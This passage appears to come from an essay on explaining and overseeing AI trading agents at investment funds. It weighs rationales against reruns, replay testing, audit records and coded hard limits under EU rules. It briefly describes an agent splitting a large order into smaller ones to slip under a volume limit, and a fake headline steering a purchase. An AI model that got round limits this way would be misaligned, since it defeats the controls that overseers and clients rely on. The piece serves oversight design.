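
A client who asks for a reason usually gets the agent's rationale, because it takes little effort to produce and is already in words. Hong and Roth's results suggest that the rationale will make the client more confident but not much better at predicting the agent. For the order in the earlier table, the fund could instead say that the agent would still approve it about 85% of the time without the strong earnings, but only about 20% of the time without both the earnings and the upgrade. With those figures,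 which come from reruns, the client has an answer to the what-if question that people found hardest to answer from an explanation.

If the fund can't rerun the decision because the vendor has retired the model, it can still tell the client what the agent saw and who approved the order, but it should label the rationale as the agent's own statement. Ren and colleagues propose that every statement in a readable account cite the records behind it. The client could then check that the earnings headline existed and reached the agent, though the citation wouldn't show that the headline affected the decision.

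Clients may also want to know whether the trade was sensible. The CFA Institute post cites the institute's professional standards, which require members to have a reasonable basis for their recommendations and to understand the limitations of their quantitative models. A portfolio manager can justify the trade in this way without knowing what caused the agent's verdict.

A risk officer deciding whether to change a prompt needs to know how the new wording affects many orders, so influence scores for one past trade are of little use. The officer could replay 300 randomly chosen past orders once each under the new prompt and have staff check for unacceptable approvals. If they find none, the true rate of such approvals is below 1% at the 95% confidence level, provided future orders resemble the past ones. The officer should also add rare cases, since a random sample of quiet days may include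 no profit warnings or trading halts. The replays would also provide evidence for the testing that ESMA expects after a material change.

An auditor testing one order may not need a causal explanation. The auditor can compare the decision log with the source feed, rerun the coded limits on the recorded order, confirm who approved it, and match the fill to the broker's statement. For such work, Ren and colleagues say nobody should sign off on any stage based on the agent's account alone. They also propose an audit agent that works only from records it cannot change. This would help with the volume of records, but the audit agent could still name a cause that the records don't support.

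If the auditor suspects that a fake headline led to the purchase, they need more than the log. Controlled replays with and without the headline can show whether it changes the approval rate.

### Explaining opaque agents or confining them to rules

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should use models they can inspect for high-stakes decisions, instead of explaining black-box models after the fact. An explanation that matched the black box in every case would be equivalent to the model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the reader can't tell which. She also argued that when the data consist of meaningful, well-structured fields, simple models often predict about as well as opaque ones. The CFA Institute post applies her warning to investment and adds that an unfaithful explanation is worse than none because it creates unjustified confidence.

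Defenders of opaque models can answer that these models do things simple ones can't. The CFA Institute post cites research by Gu, Kelly and Xiu in which machine-learning methods captured interactions between market signals that simpler models missed. This defense is stronger for language models, since nobody has a short, readable rule for judging a long analyst report. Rudin's point about structured data applies most strongly when an agent's decisions depend on a few numbers. A fund in that position should try a coded rule before deploying an agent.

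Another reply is that an imperfect explanation can be good enough for a particular purpose, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued about faithfulness. An inspectable model also doesn't guarantee good oversight. People who could see the workings of the apartment-price model missed more of its large errors than people who could not. The OCC says that a simple rules-based agent with authority to initiate transactions could pose more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts.

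Rudin's objection applies most directly to rationales and influence scores, which stand in for the model. Rerunning the agent without the upgrade uses the model itself, so it avoids that kind of error for the question it tests. But reruns cover only the cases someone thinks to try, so no number of them can guarantee that an agent will never approve an order above 3,000 shares. If the limit is in a coded rule, someone can confirm it in advance by reading the rule.

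A firm can combine the two approaches by letting the agent propose orders and having ordinary code decide whether to allow them. Authority-Inference Separation, one of the designs that Ren and colleagues reviewed, works this way. Anyone with the code and the recorded order can check whether the software applied the limits correctly.

EU rules already require something similar. Under RTS 6, firms must set limits on the price, value and volume of orders, and ESMA expects hard blocks that traders can't override. If the limit is 3,000 shares, an agent could split an order for 10,000 into ten orders of 1,000, and each would pass. ESMA therefore expects firms to check the original order and the running total as well.

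These controls record that a trade was permitted, but not why the agent made it. In the Nvidia example, the order for 1,000 shares was within the limit and the desk head approved it, so the authorisation record would be in order even though a fake headline led to the purchase. The record would be the same if the agent had bought because of strong earnings, or for no reason anyone could find.

A firm could go further and put the investment decision itself into code. The language model would only report whether a broker had upgraded the stock that week and whether earnings had beaten forecasts, and a written rule would approve the order if both were true. A reviewer could then see the reason for each approval in the rule and the reported facts, and check those facts against the sources. The model might still mistake a broker's repeated "buy" rating for an upgrade, but a person can recognise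 that error. However, the rule would not cover a takeover bid or an accounting scandal unless someone had included it, and the fund may have chosen an agent because it can respond to news that nobody wrote a rule for.
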